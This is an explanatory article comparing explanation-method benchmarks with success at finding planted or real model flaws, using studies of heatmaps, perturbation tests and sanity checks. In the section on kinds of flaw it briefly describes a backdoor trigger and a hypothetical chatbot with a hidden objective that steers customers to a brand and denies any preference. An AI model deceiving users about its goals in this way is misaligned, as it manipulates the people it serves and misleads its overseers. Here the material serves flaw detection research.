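# Do explanation benchmarks predict success at finding real model flaws?

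## Explanation methods, model flaws and the steps between them

Explanation methods are used to find out what a machine-learning model bases its outputs on. The most common kind, attribution methods, score each part of an input (a pixel, a patch, a word) by how much it mattered to the output, and the scores are usually shown as a heatmap. Researchers mostly rank these methods with automatic benchmarks. People also want explanations to help them catch a faulty model before anyone relies on it, and a method that ranks highest on a benchmark may or may not be good at that.

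*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case. An engineer has to decide whether to deploy a trained network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays at a hospital. She has the network, a set of X-rays and explanation software. The network relies on a hospital tag that appears in some of the images, but she doesn't know this. If her test images come from the same source as the training images, the tag predicts the label there too, so the accuracy figures look fine.

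Something close to this has happened with real data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia and one where 1.2% were. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a ranking puts a random sick patient above a random healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) A network could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the images, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The pneumonia model trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 on images from a third. When the researchers gave both training systems the same pneumonia rate, the gap nearly disappeared.

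### How the methods work

The simplest attribution method is the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) took the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and used its size as the pixel's importance. The derivative measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, but the resulting maps tend to be noisy. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reduces this noise by averaging the gradient maps of about 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added.

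A gradient can also be zero for an input that the output depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a tiny network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x scores zero even though it is the network's only input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from a neutral baseline input, usually a black image, to the real input. It averages each pixel's gradient along the line and multiplies the average by that pixel's total change. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so x scores 0.5 × 2 = 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The method can miss some flaws because a pixel that equals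 its baseline value scores zero. With a black baseline, the pixels of a black mark score zero however much the model depends on them.

Guided Backpropagation comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014). Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. An ordinary gradient calculation skips the units that were off for a given image, and Guided Backpropagation also discards any negative values on the way back through the network (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). The resulting maps are sharp, but *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) showed that the "cat" and "dog" maps for a photo of both animals look nearly the same. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) found that resetting the network's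 upper layers barely changes the maps from methods in this family, which is worrying for a tool meant to explain the network's decisions.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map separates cat from dog well but is blurry, because it stretches a small grid (14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used) over the whole image.

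Three more methods need no gradients. Occlusion, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), slides a grey square across the image and records the class probability at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not its ball, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides an image into patches and greys out random sets of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on these altered copies, with copies closer to the original image counting more. The linear model's weights are the explanation. The paper notes that LIME cannot explain, for example, a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro", because no patch is responsible for the label.

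SHAP approximates the Shapley value, an idea from economics for dividing a shared cost. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is switched from its baseline to its actual value, taken over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time. SHAP approximates this average because n features have n! orders. The Shapley value can disagree with Integrated Gradients even when both are computed exactly. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective", and if they are right, no benchmark can settle it by measuring accuracy.

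Some explanations are not heatmaps:

- **Concept activation (TCAV).** The user collects images that share a concept, say X-rays with a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to tell their internal activations from those of other images. That gives a direction inside the network, and TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to movement along it. The user has to think of the concept first.
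- **Influence functions.** These rank the training examples by how much the loss on one test image would change if a training example counted for more. A tagged test image whose top-ranked training images all carry tags would be a strong hint.
- **Feature synthesis.** The software starts from a blank image and adjusts the pixels to push a class score as high as possible, with a penalty that keeps pixel values small. The resulting picture depicts what the model associates with the class in general. It does not explain any particular prediction.

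### Three kinds of flaw

A spurious correlation links the label in the training data to a feature that has no real connection to the task, such as the hospital tag. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject, occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. Deciding that a feature is spurious takes knowledge of the subject, because a hospital tag and a clue that a radiologist would use can both correlate with the label in the data.

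A backdoor, or trojan, is an implanted link between a specific feature, called the trigger, and an unexpected output. For example, a classifier might label any photo with a small yellow square in the corner as a bird. It would still handle ordinary test photos normally, because they don't contain the square.

A hidden objective is a goal or tendency that a model acquired in training and does not disclose when asked. For example, a chatbot might steer customers toward one brand and deny having any preference. The input may contain no single word to highlight, so investigators of language models also use other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into features that people can try to label.

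In most experiments the researchers plant the flaw themselves, because then they know the right answer.

### From explanation to discovery

For the engineer to find the tag with a heatmap method, five things have to go right.

1. Some of the X-rays she inspects contain the tag, and she asks for the explanation of the class that goes with it.
2. The heatmap shows the tag.
3. She notices.
4. She forms the right hypothesis, that the model treats the tag as a sign of arthritis. She could also conclude that bright objects always light up in heatmaps, or that the tag distracts the model a little.
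5. A check confirms it. She can paste the tag onto untagged X-rays and count how often the prediction flips to arthritis.

In principle the engineer might also see something odd in the heatmaps of untagged X-rays, but she would have to guess the cause without seeing it. Other methods are difficult at different steps. TCAV requires the hypothesis before it can produce anything. Feature synthesis needs no X-rays, so it can be used even if her sample lacks the tag, but she has to recognize a hospital tag in a strange artificial picture.

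Benchmarks mostly test whether the heatmap shows what the model uses. A localization benchmark scores the overlap between the heatmap and a region marked as correct in advance. A perturbation benchmark scores how the model's output changes when software removes or restores the highlighted parts. Neither involves a reader, and both use images that have already been chosen. Smilkov and colleagues, who had no ground truth to compare against, judged maps partly by whether the highlights fell on the object and not the background. A heatmap that accurately shows a model relying on the background would fail that test.

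A few experiments show how much the remaining steps matter. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to pick the better of two text classifiers from explanations of a handful of documents. With the same explanation method, the workers did much better when an algorithm chose the documents to cover as many important words as possible than when the documents were random. The researchers also built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with machine-learning training. Before seeing explanations, 12 of the students mentioned snow as a possible feature; afterwards, 25 did. The explanations helped the students notice and interpret the flaw, but the experimenters had already found revealing inputs, since the ten pictures included a wolf without snow and a husky with it, both misclassified.

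Results are not always so good, even with revealing inputs. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues (2020), heatmaps plainly highlighted a planted background, and many participants saw that the highlights were in the wrong place, yet as a group they did not firmly reject the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also supports a distinction between what an explanation shows and what people conclude from it. It reports that explanations contain a significant amount of information about spurious signals, even when the signal is not known in advance, but leaves open whether a person can extract it.

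The probabilities in this table are invented to illustrate such a chain, and each one assumes that every step above it has succeeded.

| | Starting point | Better heatmaps | Better choice of X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected X-rays contain the tag | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Heatmap shows the tag | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Engineer notices it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Engineer forms the right hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
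| **Chance of reaching the right hypothesis** | **5.4%** | **5.9%** | **10.8%** |

Raising the heatmap's reliability from 0.9 to 0.99 would be a large improvement on a benchmark, but it raises the final probability by only half a percentage point. Doubling the chance that the inspected X-rays include the tag doubles the final probability, and this need not be hard. If 1% of X-rays carry the tag, the engineer has an 18% chance of seeing at least one tag when she looks at 20 random X-rays, and about a 40% chance when she looks at 50.

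The example understates how much benchmark gains can help, because it starts with a heatmap that is already good. If the method showed the tag only one time in ten, raising that to 0.9 would multiply the chance of discovery by nine, and a benchmark that weeded out such methods would be very useful. The table also holds the other rows fixed. A cleaner heatmap could well make the tag easier to notice, so a benchmark gain would raise the chance of discovery in two ways, while a sharper but misleading heatmap could make the tag harder to notice. The product also covers only flaws that exist, not false alarms, where a heatmap highlights a tag that the model ignores. The final check has to catch those.

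### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well scores on a test predict success at the task the test represents. An entrance exam has predictive validity if students with higher marks go on to do better in the course, and an explanation benchmark has it if methods that score higher are also better at finding real model flaws. There are two ways to measure a benchmark's predictive validity, and they answer different questions.

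One way to test this is to correlate each method's average benchmark score with how often people using it find the flaw. This would tell the engineer whether the benchmark winner helps most, which is what she needs to know when she chooses software. But user studies are expensive and rarely cover many methods. With five methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and with three it has to exceed 0.997. The study also needs a group that sees no explanations, since the benchmark winner could be the best of several methods that all fail to help.

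The other approach is to correlate across images. Each data point is a single image explained by one method, and the correlation tests whether people do better on images where the heatmap scored higher. The data are plentiful, but a positive correlation is easy to misread. A large object in the middle of a photo is easy for a heatmap to cover and easy for a person to judge, so the two scores would rise together even if nobody looked at the heatmap. A correlation across images also doesn't show which method to pick. Higher-scoring heatmaps might help people more within every method, while the method with the highest average score might still produce heatmaps that are hard to read.

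## How localization and perturbation benchmarks score an explanation

Localization benchmarks compare a heatmap with a region that a person has marked in the image. Perturbation benchmarks compare it with how the model's output changes when software alters the image. The same heatmap can score well on one type and badly on the other, as an invented example shows.

A three-by-three grid divides a photo of a wolf in the snow into nine square tiles. The wolf faces the camera and fills the middle column, and snow covers the bottom row, so the bottom middle tile contains both snow and paws. The classifier ignores the animal, much like the wolf detector that Ribeiro and colleagues built. Its probability for "wolf" is 0.9 when all three snow tiles are visible, 0.6 with two, 0.3 with one and 0 with none. An attribution method produces a heatmap that describes this classifier correctly. The heatmap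 highlights the bottom row and is brightest in the bottom left corner.

### Overlap with a marked region

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the simplest localization test, the pointing game. A heatmap is a hit if its brightest point lies on an object of the class in question, and a miss otherwise. The score for a class is hits / (hits + misses), and the final score is the average over classes. The wolf heatmap is a miss because its brightest point is on the snow.

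Large, central objects make the pointing game easy. On one standard photo collection, always pointing at the middle of the image scored 69.5%, while the gradient scored between 76.0% and 79.3%, depending on the network. The researchers therefore also reported results on a harder subset, where the objects cover less than a quarter of the image and something else is also present. On that subset, pointing at the middle scored 42.6% and the gradient scored between 56.8% and 61.4%.

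Intersection over union (IoU) compares whole regions:

IoU = area that both regions cover / area that at least one of them covers

IoU runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A heatmap has no sharp border, so the software first has to turn it into a region. In weakly supervised localization, where the network is trained on class labels but not boxes, the software keeps the pixels above some threshold and draws the tightest box around them. The result counts as a success if that box's IoU with a human-drawn box is at least 0.5. In the example, the highlighted row and the wolf's column share one tile and together cover five, so the IoU is 1/5 = 0.2, a failure.

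Methods can rank very differently on pointing and box-drawing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed a contrastive method that subtracts, for example, the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". It scored highest in the pointing game on every network and photo collection they tried. On the box test it was wrong for 57.0% of images, against 41.6% for the plain gradient and 38.7% for their method without the subtraction. The contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, so the point lands on the object but the box is too small.

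A worse problem is that the wolf heatmap lost points for being right. The classifier ignores the wolf, yet a heatmap that highlighted the middle column would score a hit and an IoU of 1. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) made the same objection in *RISE*, using the example of a classifier that recognizes cars by the road under them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues list real examples among their failures. Their map for "sink" highlighted the faucet, and their map for "skis" highlighted the ski poles, which they attributed to the objects often appearing together. The pointing game counts these maps as misses, even though they would be useful leads for someone looking for spurious correlations.

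Box scores are more informative when there is good reason to think the model uses the object, because a heatmap that misses the object is then probably wrong. That assumption fails for a model that relies on a spurious correlation, and people can badly misjudge what a model uses. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text and then blanked out the questions. The model kept its answer 64.0% of the time, even though a person marking the important words would surely have included the question.

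### Ground truth by construction

Researchers can avoid human-drawn bounding boxes by generating the images themselves. If only certain shapes determine the label, they know which pixels a good classifier should use and can score heatmaps against those pixels.

Training may still not produce the intended classifier. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) generated images with relevant objects both in the center and at the edge. Their trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A heatmap that correctly left out the central objects would have lost points, just like the heatmap of the snow.

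They therefore set the network's weights by hand as well. The task was to name the color that covers the most pixels among several colored patches. The network detects each color and counts its pixels, so every patch pixel matters and all of them matter equally. With aⱼ as the heatmap's score for pixel j and gⱼ as the true value, the researchers computed

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|  and  recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

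Precision is the share of the heatmap's total weight that falls on relevant pixels. Recall measures how much of the relevant area the heatmap covers. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but gave some positive scores and others negative, even among neighboring pixels of similar color. A method that fails in such a simple setting is hard to trust elsewhere, but passing is little evidence of how it will perform on a large trained network.

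Researchers can also test for false alarms. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, trained a network to tell shapes apart, then added a bright pixel to the corner of one class's images at test time only. They tried four methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, and several marked the pixel as important. The researchers count this as an error because the network cannot have learned to use the pixel. That is a little too strict, since a network can react to something it never saw in training. Planting a flaw in the network removes some of the doubt about whether it uses a feature, and the known position of a backdoor trigger can serve as the marked region.

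### Deleting and inserting pixels

Perturbation tests need no marked region. Petsiuk and colleagues defined the two best-known ones, deletion and insertion, along with an attribution method, RISE, which covers an image with many random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their score in the heatmap.
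2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with a fill value, such as gray, and record the class probability.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

If pₖ is the probability after k of n steps, the area is

deletion = (1/n) · Σ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ)/2, summed over k = 1 to n

A low score is good, because removing the pixels that matter should make the probability drop quickly. For the heatmap of the snow, the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0, then stays at 0, so the score is (0.75 + 0.45 + 0.15)/9 = 0.15. Insertion instead starts from an empty or blurred canvas and adds the top-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good.

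This table compares the heatmap of the snow with one that highlights the wolf's column from top to bottom and ranks the other tiles in the same direction.

| | Heatmap of the snow | Heatmap of the wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | hit |
| IoU (higher is better) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.28 |

On this evidence, someone looking for flaws should prefer perturbation tests, but the example makes these tests look better than they are. It assumes that the snow tiles contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, find the same assumption behind erasure tests in general, and they don't endorse it. The example also assumes that covering a tile only hides what is there.

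For text models, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only those words remain. It also lists a third measure of faithfulness, which checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. Integrated Gradients passes this check automatically because its formula guarantees the sum.

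### Unfamiliar inputs and the fill value

A network trained on ordinary photos has had no training on images with gray patches. If graying out part of an image lowers the predicted probability, the cause may be the missing evidence or the image's unfamiliar appearance.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photos correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photo, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it.

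The errors can also be biased in one direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". Black patches over irrelevant parts of the scan change the label to "healthy", though the tumor is still visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on clean and on masked images. A simple linear correction to the network's outputs reduces the bias about as well as retraining does, and sometimes better. With little computation, this correction would improve perturbation tests and methods like LIME and SHAP, which also work by masking.

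The fill value also affects which method scores best. In a linear model with output 2x₁ + x₂ and pixel values x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 0.2, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 0.9. With a zero fill, the best heatmap therefore ranks x₂ first, as Gradient × Input does by multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value. If the test adds random noise to a pixel instead, the same noise changes the output twice as much when added to x₁ as when added to x₂, whatever the pixel values are. The best heatmap then ranks x₁ first, as the plain gradient does.

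In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove the general result for linear models. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion get the best deletion scores when deleted pixels are filled with zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do best when the fill is uniform noise. Neither group is wrong, because the first estimates the effect of making a pixel black and the second estimates the effect of changing it slightly.

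The fill color in a deletion test matters for finding flaws. A black fill can't expose Integrated Gradients' blind spot for black marks, because painting a black pixel black changes nothing.

On a real image network, Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on the fill. The insertion ranking was much steadier because of a flaw in the test. Insertion starts from an image that is unfamiliar to the network, so methods do well if they get the network out of that state in few steps. About 80% of the insertion score came from altered images that were very unfamiliar to the network, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that still resembled its training data. None of the common fills the researchers tested both removed the information and kept the images familiar. They propose generating a fill for each network, an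 image that produces no activity in its second-to-last layer.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), to deal with unfamiliar inputs. For each attribution method, they

1. compute a heatmap for every training and test image,
2. replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average color,
3. train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and
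4. measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger drop in accuracy counts as a better heatmap, because the retrained network has already learned from images with gray areas, so the drop should come from lost information. A toy problem with 16 features, only four of them informative, shows the difference retraining makes. When the researchers removed features in the worst possible order, useless ones first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

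The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map. Two variants of SmoothGrad clearly beat the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Testing eighteen methods at five removal levels on three image collections, with five training runs each, requires training 1,350 networks. It also evaluates networks other than the one that produced the heatmaps, which is a serious drawback when the goal is to find spurious correlations. Suppose a heatmap method correctly finds the snow in every wolf photo, and ROAR removes it. A network trained on the altered photos can learn to recognize the wolves themselves, so its accuracy may hardly drop, and the method gets a poor score. Hooker and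 colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may hold up until every redundant feature is gone, and they measure at several removal levels for that reason. But a spurious feature is nearly always at least partly redundant with the real one, so anyone looking for such flaws will normally face this problem.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished heatmaps without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add any information about the model, yet ROAR scores often improved. They attribute this to a further bias, toward blurry masks, which they also found in a related benchmark called ROAD.

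### Disagreement between metrics

If these tests all measured faithfulness, they should roughly agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using methods from psychological testing that measure whether a test gives consistent results. They used one small network, trained on tiny photos of ten classes, and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a photo without using the network.

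Their main metric was the average drop in the network's output f over L deletion steps,

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), summed over k = 1 to L

averaged over all images, where x₀ is the original image and xₖ the image after k steps. When the most relevant pixels go first, the drop should be large. When the least relevant go first, it should be small. A faithful method should do well both ways.

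When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, Gradient × Input scored best with the average color as the replacement, and SHAP scored best with random colors. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the ranking reversed, with Gradient × Input last and the edge detector among the best. An edge detector gives low scores to plain areas of color, and replacing those with an average color removes little that the network needs, so a method that uses no information about the network can score very well.

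The metrics also ranked methods inconsistently from image to image. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48 with the edge detector included and 0.37 without it, because the detector's fairly consistent rank raised agreement. This should worry anyone who inspects images one at a time, because the method with the best average score may not be the best for a given image.

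AOPC also correlated weakly, at 0.00 to 0.34 depending on the attribution method, with another metric that changes one pixel at a time and compares the effect with that pixel's score. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested only one network, so their results show that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

Later work has found similar problems elsewhere. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better at deletion and spread-out maps at insertion, and uses this to explain why RISE excels at insertion and its own method at deletion. Ju and colleagues compared three methods for text. One scores a word by deleting it and another by swapping in likely alternatives, and each won on the test that changed words in the same way. The third method came last on both tests but won when the researchers designed a test that resembled it. They conclude that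 a perturbation test is itself an attribution method, so a high score mostly shows that the method being scored resembles the test.

### Which methods lead now

The broadest recent comparison, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 explanation methods on eight image networks with the same 1,000 photos. Seven of the networks were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and pass information between them, and one was an older convolutional network.

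In the pointing game, Grad-CAM came first or tied for first on five of the eight networks, with a perfect score on three. But the boxes around the objects were so large that a random point scored about 0.61. A second test measured the share of each heatmap's total weight that fell inside the object's exact outline, where a random map scores 0.18. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network in this test, and VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight. Grad-CAM did poorly on both measures on the two networks with linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. Its pointing score on one of these networks was 0.55, worse than random.

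In the pointing game, the average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, so a ranking from one network is weak evidence about the ranking from another.

Faithfulness correlation, which changes random sets of pixels and compares the effect with the heatmap's scores, did not distinguish between the methods. Every method averaged between −0.072 and 0.085 on every network, and the differences between methods were well within chance (p = 0.57). The setup may be partly responsible, because each trial changed only 224 of about 50,000 pixels and the researchers ran 20 trials per image instead of the software's default of 100.

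*Learn to Rank* (2026) reports that AHA, a method that learns how to rank pixels, had the best overall score for insertion minus deletion in perturbation tests on vision transformers. The score was averaged over black, average-color and blurred fills, which is a sensible response to the fill problem. A method that learns a ranking could still end up tuned to ranking-based tests, so the paper adds other metrics.

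| Test | Methods in the lead | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game with boxes | Grad-CAM on most networks, SmoothGrad by average rank | A random point already scores about 0.61 |
| Share of heatmap inside the outline | VarGrad and Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM fails with linear attention |
| Insertion minus deletion | AHA | Many of the altered images are unfamiliar to the network |
| ROAR (2018 results) | VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared | Blurry masks tend to score better |

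VarGrad appears twice, which is some evidence in its favor. But on one of the eight networks, tiny changes to a photo could completely change its heatmap.

### The weight-randomization check

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simpler test that gives no ranking. What a trained network has learned is in its weights, so randomizing the weights should change a heatmap that describes the network.

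For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. In a deep network, the researchers randomize the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input. In a separate version, they randomize one layer at a time, leaving the others unchanged. Each time, they compare the new heatmap with the original, for example by the correlation between the two rankings of pixels. A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels, so that it has nothing real to learn, and checks that its heatmaps look different from the original network's.

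Guided Backpropagation fails, and so does Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Wang and colleagues point out that these methods had done well on other metrics. A method can thus rank high on a benchmark even if its output depends mainly on the photo. Someone using it to inspect a faulty model would see much the same picture as with a sound one.

Yona and Greenfeld dispute how much a failure proves. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), they show that the result depends on the images. If a photo contains one object on a plain background, the heatmaps of a trained and a random network may both cover that object and look similar, even if the method is sound. They built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that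 the network used, and both it and the plain gradient passed the check. They see no reason to prefer either method on the basis of such checks.

The objection weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation but gives little reason to rely on it. Highlighting the right one of two separate objects is easier than, say, picking out a small tag on top of an X-ray. Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new kind of image network. The check is best at catching methods whose explanations don't depend on the model, but a method can pass it and still be misleading.

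### The case for the benchmarks

Automatic tests are fast and repeatable. Nishankar and colleagues timed Grad-CAM at about 27 milliseconds per image, so 1,000 heatmaps would take about half a minute. Occlusion, the slowest method they timed, took 11 seconds per image and would need about three hours. Other researchers can repeat the test with the same images and settings, and developers can run it after every change to a method, which they can't do with a user study.

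Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model would not need one. They also argue that success at a task doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions will improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

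This is a good reason to care about faithfulness when looking for flaws. An engineer could use the punctuation system to decide which predictions to doubt, but she would never find the hospital tag with it. If she needs to know what the model relies on, an unfaithful heatmap can help only by luck.

The argument does not show that a more faithful heatmap is more useful, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that it does. They accept that measuring usefulness matters for some purposes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that each need their own tests. The argument also depends on the benchmarks measuring faithfulness, which is hard to maintain when a different fill color can change which method scores best.

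Jacovi and Goldberg suggest giving up on perfect faithfulness and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or set of inputs. For the engineer, that means asking whether the heatmap highlights the tag when, and only when, the model relies on it. Measuring this requires models with known flaws.

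## Detecting planted spurious correlations

Adebayo and colleagues planted spurious correlations in image classifiers in 2020 and did so again in 2022, along with other flaws. Both times they scored the explanations and tested whether people who saw them rejected the model, so the scores can be compared with human judgment.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

For the 2020 study, the researchers started with about 10,000 photos of birds and dogs and pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They trained a small network on these pictures to tell birds from dogs. To confirm that it had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals. It gave the label that matched the background 97% of the time.

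They then computed heatmaps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with two masks. The strict mask gives full weight to the background and none to the animal. The relaxed mask weights the strict one by the heatmap that the same method produces for the background alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the relaxed mask, which the researchers took as evidence that heatmaps can reveal the flaw. Against the strict mask, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08.

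VarGrad had the best relaxed score, 0.98, and the second-worst strict score. The relaxed mask comes from the method's own output, so the relaxed score partly measures the method's consistency with its own output.

For the human trial, the researchers recruited 54 people, most with some machine-learning experience, through a university mailing list. They played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers and judged a different model, a larger network that sorts dogs into ten breeds. In the flawed version's training photos, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. Participants saw four dogs at a time, with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale.

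| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with strict mask | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Match with relaxed mask | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Normal model, median rating (mean) | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Flawed model, median rating (mean) | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

Participants clearly preferred the normal model when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad explanations, but rated the flawed model slightly higher with Integrated Gradients. Yet Integrated Gradients had the highest strict score of all 15 methods, so anyone who chose a method by that score would have picked the least helpful of the three. Three methods are far too few to establish a negative correlation, and the scores come from a different network and task. Still, nothing here suggests that explanations help people more when they match the mask better.

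The researchers concluded overall that participants relied mainly on the model's predictions. That fits the other faults they tested, such as a network trained on random labels, which participants could recognize as faulty because it named the wrong breeds. For the model with planted backgrounds, most participants said the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. They may have rejected this model less firmly than the others because the test photos had the same backgrounds as the training photos, so the predictions would have looked fine.

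The trial had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show how much the heatmaps contributed.

### Structural similarity as a score

The match scores above are values of structural similarity (SSIM), a measure from research on image quality. It compares two pictures patch by patch. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula for a pair of patches:

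SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c) × (2σ₁₂ + d) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + d)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two patches, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and c and d are small constants. The first factor is close to 1 when the patches are equally bright, and the second is close to 1 when their light and dark areas line up. If two patches have the same average and variance, SSIM is roughly their correlation.

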